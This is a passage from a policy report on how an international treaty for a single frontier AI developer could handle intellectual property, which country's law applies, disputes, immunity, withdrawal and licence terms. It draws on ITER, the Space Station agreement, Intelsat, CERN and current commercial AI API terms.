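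This broader duty could easily stop the drug's development. In the earlier example, a successful drug would earn the firm $2.5 billion before trial costs, and the firm would need $2 billion to break even on its trials. If competition from licensees cut that profit by more than a fifth, even after counting the royalties they paid, the firm would not run the trials.

The duty to offer equal terms could also hurt poorer members. A drug firm might agree to a cheap licence for a country that could not afford the normal price. If the other members could all demand the same terms, the firm would probably refuse the discount. Licensing to non-members would be even harder, because all forty states would have to agree on the rules, and one government with a competing drug industry could block them.

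The contractor from state C presents a more serious problem. If it invented a better training method while working for the sole developer, ITER's rules would give every member a free licence to use the method in public research. Forty governments could then pass it to their universities. ITER can share research this freely because a fusion experiment is expensive to repeat and decades away from a commercial product. Copying ITER's grades for AI would release the training research that the monopoly exists to contain, whereas most members want to spread the commercial use of finished models.

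### Redrawing the boundary for AI

A treaty on AI could define its grades by what somebody does with the technology, whatever their industry. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme did something similar. Participants had free access to one another's results and background technology if they needed them to carry out the project, as Cowey (2017), in *Collaborating with industry*, explained. If they needed them to exploit their own results, they could get access on fair and reasonable terms. The sole developer's version might look like this:

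| Activity | Who receives a licence, and on what terms |
|---|---|
| Training or improving the most capable models | The sole developer only, free of charge, with no right to pass it on |
| Testing models for safety, and public research that uses them | Researchers in every member state, free of charge, on the developer's own servers |
| Building products on the models | Firms in every member state, on terms no less favourable than others receive |
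| Using or selling an invention made with the models | The user owns the invention and need not license it |

The first row is based on ITER's rule for suppliers' trade secrets, which lets the organisation use a secret only for its own machine. Under the last row, the drug firm would control its compound, and the manufacturer in state D would have to negotiate a licence.

Some inventions would fall into two rows. An application firm might use the model to design a faster chip useful for both weather forecasting and training AI. The treaty could give such inventions to the sole developer, but then the developer could claim a large part of the computer industry. A better rule would let the firm own the chip but require permission to sell it for training. That would still depend on knowing how buyers used the chips.

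The boundary between public research and commerce is not much clearer. A university might find a compound with free access and then set up a company to sell it. The developer could charge for that access once the company had sales, but this would in effect be a reach-through royalty. It would be simpler to give universities a fixed amount of free use and claim nothing later.

Adapting a model is harder to classify. A hospital that retrains the model on its own records is building a product, but further training could also produce a model that belongs in the first row. Any limit on the computing power used for this training would have to fall as training methods improved. ITER's annex is part of the treaty, so every member must ratify any change to it. That would be much too slow here, and a council of the member states would need the power to move the boundary by a large majority. Unless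 the danger was urgent, the council should also give firms time to adjust, because a product that was lawful when a firm began work on it might need the developer's permission by the time it was ready to sell.

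## Which country's law applies and who settles disputes

Firms and governments would disagree about these boundaries however carefully member states drew them. Someone would have to decide which country's law applied and which court or tribunal could hear the case. The governments that built the International Space Station had a similar problem, because they joined their laboratories in orbit, where no country's patent law applied.

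### The Space Station's rule

Fifteen governments signed the International Space Station's main agreement on 29 January 1998, according to the International Bar Association's *Scientific research aboard the International Space Station*. The United States was at first ready to claim jurisdiction over the whole station. Ferrazzani and Farand, who were both lawyers at the European Space Agency (ESA), recall in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* that the other governments objected and that the discussions took months. In the end, each partner kept jurisdiction over the modules it supplied.

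Article 21, reproduced in the Japanese space agency JAXA's *Article 21 Intellectual Property*, applies this compromise to intellectual property. For the purposes of intellectual property law, an activity in a module counts as having occurred only in the state that registered the module. If a Canadian astronaut uses a patented process in Japan's laboratory, the use legally takes place in Japan, so the patent's owner needs a Japanese patent to object. The article is explicit that Japanese intellectual property law applies to what American astronauts create in the Japanese module, although the law firm Fish & Richardson calls it unclear who has jurisdiction.

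Europe needed a special rule because ESA registers the European laboratory, Columbus, on behalf of eleven states and has no patent law of its own. Any of those states may treat an activity in Columbus as having occurred on its territory, so a single act could legally occur in both Germany and Italy.

Article 21 determines where an act takes place, but not who owns the resulting invention. The owner might be an astronaut's employer or a company that paid for the experiment, depending on their contracts and on national law. Where somebody makes an invention doesn't usually affect whether they can patent it, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out, although the location can determine which court hears an infringement claim. Catalano Sgrosso concludes in *Intellectual Property Protection, a Financial Aspect of the ISS* that a foreign astronaut must first apply for a patent in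 the state that registered the module, but Article 21 contains no such duty, and its rule on secrecy suggests the opposite.

### Secrecy, double claims and goods in transit

Many governments restrict patent applications abroad so that officials can first check whether an invention matters for national security. The United States applies its restriction to inventions made there, while Britain applies its own to residents whose inventions have a military or security use. A team with members in both countries may need permission from both.

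An American module counts as American territory, so a Japanese researcher who invented something there could have needed American permission to apply for a patent in Japan. Article 21 prevents this by barring a partner state from using its secrecy laws to delay or block an application in another partner state if the inventor is neither a national nor a resident of the first state. The rule applies only if the second state has its own way of protecting classified applications, and that state can still order secrecy once it receives the application.

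Under the same rule, state B could not delay the drug firm's application in state A merely because the model ran in B. That would be valuable if B had a competing drug industry. But the rule would also let a user who discovered a better way to train AI apply in the member state with the weakest secrecy system. The treaty should exclude such inventions from the rule and send them to a joint security office with a short deadline.

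The European exception let a patent owner sue over one act in several countries, so Article 21 allows an owner to recover damages in only one European state for the same infringement in Columbus. If different owners sue in different states, a court may pause the later case. Once one of them has collected damages, nobody can collect again for that act.

European states must also recognise one another's licences for work in Columbus. A company that complies with a licence enforceable in Italy is not liable for infringement in Germany. This is convenient, but if different companies owned the Italian and German patents, the rule, read literally, would let a user buy the cheaper licence and be protected against both owners. That risk is small in one laboratory, but if forty states adopted the rule for an AI service, firms would have good reason to look for the owner that charged least.

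The last rule protects equipment on its way to or from the station. A Japanese instrument bound for the Japanese module doesn't infringe an American patent merely by passing through Florida before launch. The rule covers physical objects, so an AI treaty would need to extend it to data. Encrypted model weights might pass through cables in half a dozen countries on their way to another data centre.

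### Little evidence of use

No published court judgment seems to have depended on Article 21. Ferrazzani and Farand wrote in 2014 that the partners had made decisions "without a trace of dispute", but they were describing the management of the station, not court cases about patents. The station usually has a crew of about seven, and its partners can settle most rights by contract before an experiment is launched. An AI service used by thousands of firms would lead to disputes much sooner.

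Countries have also been slow to bring their laws into line with the agreement. It took effect for Europe only in 2007, and until then Europe took part mainly under a one-page interim arrangement. ESA's *Patents and space-related inventions* names only the United States and Germany as countries that have extended their patent laws to space modules. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, Canada, Germany and France later made the whole agreement part of their national law, while Britain took no particular step. They concluded that the laws of the eleven European states apply in Columbus fully, partly or not at all.

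Forty governments could easily repeat this. If half of them signed an AI treaty but left their patent laws unchanged, a firm could win a dispute under the treaty and still lose in a national court. The sole developer should not offer its service to firms in a state until that state has changed its patent law.

### Applying the rule to data centres

State B's law would already apply to the building and machines of a data centre there, so the data centre wouldn't need an artificial legal territory as a space module does. The useful part of Article 21 for AI is the word "only", which prevents other states from claiming that the same act also took place on their territory.

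Forethought's draft treaty would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding states. If every use of a model counted as taking place where the computers were, about half of that use could fall under American patent and secrecy law. Most member states would have no data centre, and so no legal say over what their own firms did with the models. The European exception would give all forty member states a say, but a single question from a chemist could then be subject to forty different patent laws.

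The manufacturer's position in state D depends on the patents there, regardless of where the model ran. Location matters more when the computation itself might infringe a patent. Suppose a rival holds a patent in state A, but not in state B, on a method of screening molecules. The firm's chemists work in A, and the model uses the rival's method on machines in B. The table shows how three possible tests would treat this case.

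| Test | Result for the screening method | If three data centres share the run | If the chemists work in three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computer is | No infringement, because the rival has no patent in B | Perhaps no infringement anywhere, because no site carries out the whole method | No change |
| Where the user is | Probably infringement in A | No change | Three patent laws may apply at once |
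| One law chosen by treaty | Depends on the chosen law | No change | No change |

#### Where the computer is

This test is easy to apply because engineers can record which machine did what. But the developer chooses the machine, so it could easily abuse the test by sending each job to the country with the most convenient law. Governments could also weaken patent protection to attract data centres.

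Splitting a run across several sites might defeat the test, because infringing a patented method generally means performing every step. An American appeals court ruled on a simpler case in 2005, involving BlackBerry emails that passed through a relay in Canada. The court held that customers had used the patented system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there, but that nobody had used the patented method there, because one of the steps took place in Canada. A large AI model can divide its work among many more machines than an email service can, and this could avoid a patent even if nobody intended it to.

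#### Where the user is

Japan's highest court has moved towards judging patent infringement by the user's location. FC2, a Nevada company, ran video services that displayed viewers' comments, using a program that its servers in the United States sent to users in Japan. Dwango, a Japanese company, held a Japanese patent on such programs. In March 2025 the court ruled unanimously that FC2 had infringed the patent (Supreme Court of Japan, *Judgments of the Supreme Court*, 2025). It found "no special meaning" in the server's location abroad, noting that the program reached users automatically when they opened the page, that it had its effect in Japan, and that nothing suggested Dwango was economically unaffected.

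In that case, the program ended up on the user's own device, whereas the sole developer would keep its model on its own machines and send out only answers. A second ruling on the same day is closer to the developer's arrangement. It concerned a system of servers abroad and terminals in Japan (translation from Japan's Intellectual Property High Court), and the court again found infringement. Jones Day's *Japanese Supreme Court Building a System That Includes a Server Located Outside* (2025) concluded that companies can no longer avoid Japanese patents just by moving part of a system abroad. According to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Kobayashi, Tada and colleagues, 2026), the rulings still provided the framework for such cases a year later.

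A user-based test would work well for a run split across data centres, but users can move too. The drug firm could set up a small subsidiary in a state where the rival had no patent and have it submit the questions. Courts could instead consider where the firm intends to use the answers, as the Japanese court partly did, but a firm may not know that when it starts its research. The user-based test is weakest when AI agents work for days without anyone directing them, because the user's location may just be where someone happened to be when they typed a one-sentence instruction.

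#### One law chosen by treaty

The member states could instead agree that a single set of rules applies to everything people do through the sole developer's service, so moving the computers or the chemists would not change which rules apply. Fish & Richardson describes similar proposals to make space a separate jurisdiction with its own patents, and to have a United Nations body grant them and settle disputes.

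Firms would look for ways out of the system instead. If the common rules were strict, the drug firm could use the sole developer's model for most of its research, then do the last step on its own weaker model and claim that the invention came from that model. States would also argue over whose law to use. If they chose American law, Congress could change the rules for all forty of them. Rules written into the treaty would avoid this but be slow to amend.

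A common law would also change the rights of people who never agreed to it. The rival in state A has a national patent and may have no connection to the sole developer. If the common rules allowed the model to use the patented method, state A would have taken part of the rival's property and might have to compensate the rival.

No single test works for every legal issue. The treaty's own rules should decide who owns what under the sole developer's contracts, since customers can read those rules before they sign. For existing national patents, the user's location is the better test because it leaves the rival's rights in state A intact. If a company sets up a subsidiary only to ask the AI questions, the treaty would need to use the parent company's location instead. The location of the computers should matter only for matters such as fire safety, electricity and police searches.

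### Suing an organisation with immunity

A firm might know which law applied but have no court that could hear its case. States often give international organisations immunity from national courts so that no member can control them through its courts. Article 12 of the ITER agreement (US Department of Energy copy) gives ITER, in every member's territory, the immunities it needs for its work.

ITER must waive its immunity when doing so would help justice without harming the purpose of the immunity. But the ITER Council must first decide unanimously that a waiver is not against the interests of the organisation and its members. In an organisation of forty states with the same rule, the government of a competing firm's country could on its own block a waiver.

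Despite its immunity, ITER must obey French law on a list of subjects that includes nuclear safety, public health and radiation, but not patents or competition. Article 15 makes ITER liable under its contracts according to the law that applies to each one, but a right to compensation is of limited use if no court can order ITER to pay.

Immunity can also protect a company that acts for an international organisation. PanAmSat, a rival satellite operator, sued COMSAT, Intelsat's American signatory, under American competition law. An appeals court held in 1991 that COMSAT was immune for what it did as a signatory, though not for its separate business as a carrier. A contractor that ran the sole developer's models might claim similar protection.

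Some countries limit the immunity of international organisations. In a 2019 case about a power plant in India, the US Supreme Court held that a US statute gives these organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which generally does not cover commercial activity. However, a founding treaty can grant more, and states that wanted to protect an AI developer from hostile lawsuits probably would do so.

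The sole developer would sell to thousands of firms with no other supplier, so it would have a weaker claim to broad immunity than a fusion experiment that sells almost nothing. The treaty should waive immunity in advance for claims about licences, payments and patents. It should keep immunity for the weights and the data centres, because no national court should be able to seize a dangerous model to pay a debt.

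### Arbitration under Intelsat and ITER

Arbitrators, private judges whose decisions both sides agree in advance to accept, could hear these claims instead of national courts. Intelsat and ITER used very different forms of arbitration.

Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, a member could take Intelsat or another member to arbitration without the other side's consent. Each side chose one arbitrator under Annex C, and those two chose a president from a panel of eleven legal experts selected by the members. If one side refused to take part, the panel's chairman chose its arbitrator. The tribunal could demand any information it needed from Intelsat and its members. Its decision was binding, and it could cancel decisions made by Intelsat's own governing bodies.

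The arbitrators applied the two Intelsat agreements and generally accepted principles of law, not the law of any one country. This is a modest working example of governing law set by treaty. The power to demand information would also be useful in a dispute with an AI developer that held most of the evidence about what its model had done.

ITER's Article 25 contains no such obligation. Members must first talk, and then either side can ask the chair of the Council to mediate. The mediator holds a meeting and recommends a solution, all within about three months. If that fails, the members "may agree" to arbitration, so a member that expects to lose can decline. Disputes under the intellectual property annex follow the same procedure. A Japanese company that thought a Korean supplier was charging too much for a licence could therefore end up with only a recommendation.

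The Space Station's partners have also been reluctant to bind themselves. Canada and the European states exchanged letters in 1988 confirming their willingness to go to arbitration, but Ferrazzani and Farand report that these governments did not do so again when they signed the new agreement ten years later.

Proposals for AI treaties contain little on the subject. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, includes a process for resolving disputes between states, mainly so that they rarely need to take protective action against one another. Forethought's draft has no article on disputes, immunity or applicable law. It makes enforcing the agreement a major decision that needs two-thirds of the vote. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block enforcement against itself without allies, which no other member could do. Intelsat's compulsory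 arbitration would be a considerable improvement.

Annex C would be too slow for a firm that had lost access to a model. The side being sued had 60 days to choose its arbitrator, the two arbitrators had another 30 to choose a president, and if they failed, the chairman of the panel had ten more to do so. A firm could therefore wait 100 days for a tribunal that could protect its position during the case. The sole developer would need a permanent arbitrator who could restore access within days, except where the developer's security staff had evidence of a serious danger. In that case, the arbitrator should be able to review the evidence in private afterwards.

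### Options for a firm without treaty rights

Only Intelsat, its member states and its signatories could use Annex C. The signatories included some private telecommunications companies, but ordinary customers were excluded. Even signatories had given up any claim against Intelsat for losses from faulty, late or unavailable service. An application firm would need the right to bring disputes and to claim for such losses, because loss of access to the model is likely to be its most serious complaint.

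Without rights under the treaty, the drug firm could ask state A to bring the case. State A might agree, but it might also drop the claim in exchange for a concession on fishing or steel. A small firm with a good case could lose to a large one whose government cared more about the dispute.

The firm could instead insist on arbitration in its contract with the sole developer. Intelsat's management contract with COMSAT required arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, but COMSAT had far more bargaining power than most application firms would have. As a monopoly supplier, the developer could leave an arbitration clause out of its standard terms, so the treaty should require one. The treaty should also set aside money for awards, since a firm that won might otherwise be unable to collect from an organisation whose property is immune from seizure.

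According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, investment treaties can sometimes give a foreign investor in an AI data centre a direct claim against the host state, and contracts, leases and permits may count as investments as well as shares. If state B shut the data centre unfairly, a foreign company that had helped to pay for it might have a claim. The drug firm would have a much weaker one because it only bought access. The claim would also be against state B, so it would not help if the sole developer caused the loss.

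Suing a party without immunity may be the most practical choice. If the contractor from state C leaked the firm's compound, the firm could try suing in C, although the contractor might argue, as COMSAT did, that it had acted for the organisation. A firm with a patent in state D could bring an ordinary suit against the manufacturer there. Disputes between two private firms would not need an international tribunal.

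### When a member leaves

Arbitration may become unavailable when it is most needed, after a state withdraws. If a dispute arose after a state had left Intelsat, the Annex C arbitration procedure applied only if the former member agreed. An AI treaty should bind both sides to arbitrate for as long as any licence or confidentiality duty lasts.

ITER's members protected licences better. After ten years, any member except Euratom, the host, can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year. Under clause 9.2 of the annex, all existing licences continue, so a country that leaves can go on using the others' inventions for the agreed purposes, and they can go on using its inventions. Intelsat required only three months' notice, and a departing signatory kept the rights it had acquired unless it had already received compensation for them.

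A surviving licence is worth most to a holder who already has what they need to use it. A Korean laboratory with drawings of a magnet joint can keep making the joint. If state A left the AI treaty, its drug firm might still hold a valid licence to a model that ran on the sole developer's computers, but the developer could end the firm's access in seconds. The firm would keep the answers it had saved and its patents, which depend on national law.

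Under Forethought's draft, a country that left the project but did not train forbidden models could still buy access to some of its models. A country that started its own frontier training would lose that access and be excluded from all AI-related trade. This would give states a strong reason not to build a rival, but it would also harm application firms for a decision their government made. The treaty could give these firms a fixed period, perhaps two years, to finish existing projects, unless their own work was dangerous. The developer should also have to return the firms' data in a form they could use with another model.

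But if licences to training methods survived withdrawal, as ITER's research licences do, a state could join, learn how to build the most capable models, and leave with permission to use what it had learned. The treaty could cancel these licences, but the state's engineers would still know the methods, which is another reason to license the methods only to the sole developer.

If a state that hosted a data centre left, everybody would be affected. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the machines. If one government could use a switch alone, a quarrel between two founders could cut off firms in every member state. ITER does not allow its host to withdraw, but a similar rule would not stop state B from sending police into the data centre. The developer would need enough spare computing power in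 other countries to keep serving its customers, and copies of their records that state B could not reach.

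## How CERN passes technology to industry

ITER's annex and the Space Station agreement mostly cover what governments and their suppliers owe one another. A sole developer would also have to pass its technology to companies that did not help make it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had a strategy for this since 1999. It builds accelerators and detectors for physics, then looks for firms that can use the same technology in hospitals, satellites or factories.

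### Publishing and patenting

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and bars it from work for military requirements. Article III lets a member state withhold information if it thinks sharing would harm its security, but CERN has no similar exception for its own results.

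In its patent policy, CERN (2019) reasons that patents are compatible with this duty, even though they restrict the use of an invention, because a patent is itself a form of publication. The rule for staff is "patent first, publish after", because an invention must still be new when CERN applies for the patent. CERN can charge for the use of the invention, but its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) gives dissemination priority whenever it conflicts with revenue.

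CERN patents an invention only if a patent would help bring it into use outside particle physics, and never just to block others. A year after the first application, at least one company must have shown interest. After 30 months, a company must have signed a royalty-paying licence or be close to signing one. CERN generally drops patents whose income doesn't cover their cost. It estimates that protecting one invention in ten countries for twenty years could easily cost CHF 250,000, so a sole developer that wanted protection in forty member states might pay about a million francs per invention.

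### Ownership and joint work

CERN normally keeps ownership of the technology it develops. It transfers ownership only in exceptional cases, when that seems the best way to spread the technology, and it makes sure it can still use the technology freely in its own research. Its rules for work with outside partners depend on the type of project.

| Type of work | Who owns the results | Other rights |
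|---|---|---|
| Joint research, with contributions from all partners | Whichever partner produced them, or the partners jointly if they worked together | CERN can use them freely in its research, and commercially in fields that don't interest the partners |
| Research that CERN carries out for a paying company | Normally CERN | The company may get an exclusive licence if it paid for everything |
| Services and expert advice | CERN, if the work unexpectedly produces an invention | Set by contract |

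CERN's patent policy requires co-owners to agree on how to protect and use the technology, and how to share the revenue, before CERN applies for a patent. ITER's annex leaves joint inventors to work this out afterwards. Partners in joint research with CERN must list their older technology at the start. CERN can use that technology for free if its research depends on it, and can have another manufacturer make the parts.

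CERN's rules on paid research would suit application firms badly. If the sole developer treated the drug firm's request for a molecule as paid research, the developer would normally own the compound. Today's AI contracts are much more generous to customers. The ownership rule is easier to defend at CERN, where the laboratory's own engineers do most of the work and the result usually builds on its equipment.

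### Exclusive licences and prices

CERN considers granting an exclusive licence if a product needs heavy investment that a company or its investors would not otherwise risk, or if an industrial partner has paid for all the research. The company must exploit the technology to keep its exclusive rights. For spin-offs, which are start-ups founded to use CERN technology, CERN also limits exclusivity to particular fields and a fixed period, and makes it depend on agreed milestones (CERN, 2018).

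These limits would be too weak for access to a sole developer's models. If one firm had the exclusive right to build cancer-screening products on the best model, its competitors would have no comparable model to use. Exclusive licences would be safer for the developer's minor inventions.

CERN seeks a "fair share" of the revenue from commercial licences and usually charges universities and spin-offs less. Its standard terms for start-ups give a ten-year, non-exclusive licence in return for 2% of the revenue from CERN technology (CERN, 2025). The start-up pays nothing until its annual sales exceed CHF 1 million. CERN divides its net licensing income among the team that developed the technology, that team's department and a fund for further transfers.

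### CERN's distance from business

CERN's policy bars it from competing with industry or taking on a commercial role. It does research for a paying company only if no business in its member states has the necessary technology. It offers testing services only if the tests need equipment that is not readily available there. If a licensed product contains a part that only CERN makes, CERN may supply that part but must look for a company to take over production.

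The spin-off policy applies the same idea to start-ups. CERN takes no shares in them and no seats on their boards, and they cannot have their headquarters on its site. Staff may own shares but must disclose them. An inventor with a stake in a spin-off cannot begin new work at CERN on the technology the company has licensed, and staff who negotiate licences cannot hold any interest in a spin-off.

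A sole developer would need stricter rules for its staff than CERN does. An engineer who knew what the next model could do would also know which application firms were about to gain or lose customers. It might be enough for a CERN physicist to disclose shares in a sensor company, but the developer's staff should not own shares in any firm that depends on its models. Staff who leave to start a company should have to wait until their inside knowledge is out of date.

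### How much CERN transfers

CERN signed 89 knowledge transfer contracts in 2025, including 28 licences and 32 agreements for joint research. *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026) counts 316 licences since 2011. CERN earned CHF 26.1 million from its intellectual property between 2007 and 2024, or about CHF 1.5 million a year. It has spent an average of more than CHF 500 million a year on goods and services, so licensing covers almost none of its costs.

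Rosemberg and colleagues estimated that companies earned at least CHF 72.5 million a year from CERN technology. They assumed that all of CERN's income from this technology came from a 2% royalty, the rate in its current terms for start-ups. Their figures for Medipix, a family of particle-detecting chips, imply a higher rate of about 5%, since licences brought in a little over CHF 5 million in a decade on industry revenue of perhaps CHF 100 million. At 5%, the same income would imply sales of only about CHF 29 million a year.

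#### Suppliers

The study has stronger evidence on companies that sell to CERN. It compared 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with firms that had not supplied CERN, matched by country, industry, type of company and size in the year before the first order. Within five years, the suppliers' turnover was an estimated 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and they had 13% more employees. Their stock of patents was 15% larger, although this effect took about four years to appear.

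The study attributes these differences to working for CERN. That is plausible, but some of the difference may have existed before the firms worked for CERN. Two firms of the same size in the same industry can differ greatly in skill and ambition, and the more capable one is more likely to win an order from a physics laboratory.

A sole developer's contractors might also benefit less than CERN's suppliers do. In a separate survey, 54% of responding suppliers said they had entered new markets after working with CERN, and the study attributes this mainly to CERN's prestige as a customer. A cable maker can cite its work for CERN when selling to other laboratories. A company that trained frontier models for the sole developer would have no other lawful customer for that service, although a data centre builder would have many other customers.

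#### Start-ups

CERN tracks about 100 start-ups, but some are on the list only because former CERN staff or students founded them. Rosemberg and colleagues found that 27 of these companies had raised $3.8 billion. Of this, $2.5 billion was debt that the drug company Novartis raised in 2024, seven years after it bought a CERN spin-off. That debt is very weak evidence about CERN's licensing. In its summary of the study, CERN (2026) gives the total as CHF 3.2 billion without mentioning Novartis.

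### Giving away the World Wide Web

CERN earned no royalties from its best-known technology, the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web there in 1989 so that physicists in different countries could share information. By 1992, he and a colleague, Robert Cailliau, were discussing how to spread it. In *Twenty years of a free and open www*, Cailliau recalls that they considered charging for each installation, or buying the rights from CERN and starting a company. The example of Gopher, another system for finding information online, discouraged them, because its use had stagnated once the University of Minnesota began asking for royalties.

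There was also a risk that someone else would take control of the Web. According to Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today*, the main worry was the University of Illinois centre that had developed Mosaic, a popular browser. On 30 April 1993, CERN gave up all its rights to the basic Web software and let anyone use, change and distribute it.

CERN's *A short history of the Web* reports that the number of Web servers grew from just over 500 in late 1993 to 10,000 by the end of 1994. This growth was not due only to CERN's royalty-free release of the Web software, because Mosaic came out in 1993 and made the Web much easier to use. But Gopher's history suggests that royalties would have slowed the growth.

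CERN gained a common system for its scientists, badly needed help from outside programmers for its small team, and lasting prestige. It gave up possible royalties, though these might have been small if charging had driven users away. It also gave up the power to stop companies from turning the code into closed products.

To regain some of that control, CERN released the next version of its server software in November 1994 under a licence that kept the copyright and required users to credit CERN. Smith and Flückiger explain in *Licensing the Web* that the aim was to prevent appropriation, but the licence still let people distribute modified versions on their own terms. CERN later favoured "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to give others the same freedoms. It could not apply any of these conditions to the code it had released in 1993.

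CERN also stopped leading the Web's development. Berners-Lee left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 and founded a consortium to maintain the Web's standards. CERN was about to build the Large Hadron Collider on what *How the WWW came about* (Europhysics News, 2013) calls a tight budget, and it decided that further work on the Web was outside its main mission. *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019), published in the laboratory's magazine, CERN Courier, argues that CERN would release the Web again even if it knew what would follow, but under a modern open-source licence.

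### Sharing a by-product and sharing the product itself

CERN can license its technologies generously because they are by-products of its research. Its member states pay for physics and would presumably keep paying if the licences earned nothing. A company with a Medipix licence can build a medical scanner but not a rival to the Large Hadron Collider. The sole developer's members, by contrast, would be paying for the models themselves, and anyone who received the weights could run them without the developer. The members would probably also expect the models to earn back much of their cost.

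Giving dissemination priority, as CERN does, would be dangerous for weights or training methods. A treaty that copied Article II of CERN's Convention would require the sole developer to publish research that could help others build forbidden models. The duty would be hard to remove later under CERN's rule that every member state must accept an amendment. But without any duty to publish, the developer could hide accidents and embarrassing test results by calling them security matters. The treaty should require a security review before anyone publishes research on training, and require the developer to publish its safety findings unless an independent reviewer identifies a specific danger.

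Releasing software openly makes it harder for the owner to enforce other conditions, such as CERN's ban on military use. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) acknowledges that CERN cannot enforce the ban for open-source software, because the owner cannot control how people use it. A developer that kept its models on its own servers could enforce a ban much better, by closing the accounts of users who broke it. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a logistics company that serves both supermarkets and armies. Some member governments might also refuse to pay for models that their own forces could not use.

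The sole developer could still put dissemination before revenue by making its models cheap to use while keeping the weights secret. It could charge universities and small firms less, as CERN does, and publish good instructions for building on the models. This would spread many of the benefits, but users would still depend on the developer in a way that Web users never depended on CERN.

### Competition with application firms

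The rule against competing with industry would be more useful for a sole developer than for CERN. If the developer sold its own medical software, it could give that software the newest model first, or charge rival firms so much for access that they could not match its price. The developer should therefore leave finished products to application firms, and those firms would need licence terms that let them enforce this.

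There is a good argument for some exceptions, and not only for neglected diseases. If only one firm offered a tool for diagnosing a common disease, a basic public version could bring down the price. CERN's test would allow the developer to do the work itself if no firm in the member states could, but not just because a firm charged too much. The member states could permit a public product in that case if, as with drug research, a separate body built it on the same terms as outside firms.

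The boundary would be harder to draw than at CERN because a better general model can replace an application without anyone intending it to. Suppose a firm sells a program that helps lawyers draft contracts, and the next model drafts them well from a one-line request. The developer has in a sense competed with the firm, but banning the improvement would leave every other user with a worse model. The rule should cover finished products and favourable treatment but not general improvements, even though these will put some firms out of business.

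CERN avoids commercial responsibilities altogether. It normally supplies technology "as-is", without guarantees, and puts its own research ahead of customers' deadlines. A company can tolerate these terms if it has received a design and can carry on without CERN. A hospital whose software calls the sole developer's model every few seconds would need guarantees of service, and the developer should not be able to cut off customers whenever its researchers want the computers. The developer would therefore have to be a commercial supplier of models even if it never sold an application.

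### Equal opportunity for firms in member states

CERN prefers to transfer technology to companies in its member states, and aims to give those companies equal opportunities, for example by advertising its technologies widely. This promise is weaker than ITER's guarantee on commercial fusion licences, because it helps firms find out what is available but does not entitle them to the same price.

Advertising would not be nearly enough for a sole developer. If one firm received a new model six months before its competitors, it could win most of the customers in that time. The developer should announce new models to all member states simultaneously and give every firm that meets the security conditions access on the same day. It should also publish its prices and any discounts.

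Even with equal access, countries with large technology industries would build most of the products, so the benefits would be unequal. A preference for member firms would also have limits, because some of the value of AI products would still spread to non-members through supply chains, as it does at CERN. CERN places only about 2–3% of its orders in non-member countries, but Rosemberg and colleagues report that those countries receive about 13% of the resulting economic value, because CERN's suppliers buy parts and materials from them. This spread would weaken the preference as a reason to join the treaty, but it might also give excluded countries less reason to build a rival.

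## Licence terms for firms that build applications

Suppose a company in state A sells hospitals a program for reading scans, and the program sends each scan to one of the sole developer's models. A patent licence would do little for this company. Such a licence is mainly a promise not to sue, which is enough for a factory that can make the patented part itself. The scan company never receives the model's weights, so it cannot run the model and needs the developer to keep processing scans, thousands of times a day, for as long as hospitals use the program.

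The company's licence would therefore be mostly a service contract. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, customers get a non-exclusive right to use the service and build it into their own applications, but no rights in the intellectual property behind it. ConductAtlas (2026) dates OpenAI's updated version of the agreement to 1 January 2026. Firms that licensed the weights, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose for some riskier models, could also sell fine-tuning to others.

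The sole developer could use today's contracts as a first draft, but they suit a market in which an unhappy customer can switch to another developer. The table compares some terms in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing with the supplier | No competing products or services, including models | No use of outputs to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions | No competing models |
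| Notice of a price change | Usually 30 days | 14 days | Usually 30 days |
| Where customers may use the service | Supported regions | Supported countries | Available regions |
| Medical use | No specific rule in the commercial terms | Patient data only under a separate healthcare agreement | No use in clinical practice |

### Who may apply, and for what

All three suppliers choose which countries to serve. A sole developer should have to accept any member-state firm that meets published conditions. These could cover the firm's identity, its security and who controls it, since a buyer outside the treaty might otherwise get access through a small subsidiary in a member state.

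The checks on a firm should depend on the model it wants to use. A firm that wants an ordinary model to summarise invoices could register online, while one that wants the most capable biological model would go through full vetting. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* already allow customers to apply to programmes that offer restricted models or capabilities, but Anthropic can end a customer's access "with notice, if any", depending on the programme. A sole developer should have to decide on applications by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal. Detailed reasons could help a would-be weapons maker pass next time, so in sensitive cases the full reasons might go only to an independent reviewer.

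Google's terms also bar customers from using the service for anything that needs approval from a medical device regulator. Google may have good reasons for this, such as the risk of lawsuits, and a medical software company can buy from someone else. In a sole developer's contract, the same clause would keep the best models out of patient care. The developer should prohibit a short list of dangerous uses and leave the safety of ordinary products to the regulators who oversee them. If it approved uses one by one, it could also charge each industry according to how badly that industry needed the model.

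### Training other models

Anthropic's ban on competing products is the broadest of the three. Read literally, it would let Anthropic object to any customer whose product rivals one of its own. If a sole developer had this clause and launched a program for reading scans, any customer that already sold one would immediately be in breach of contract. The ban should cover only competing models.

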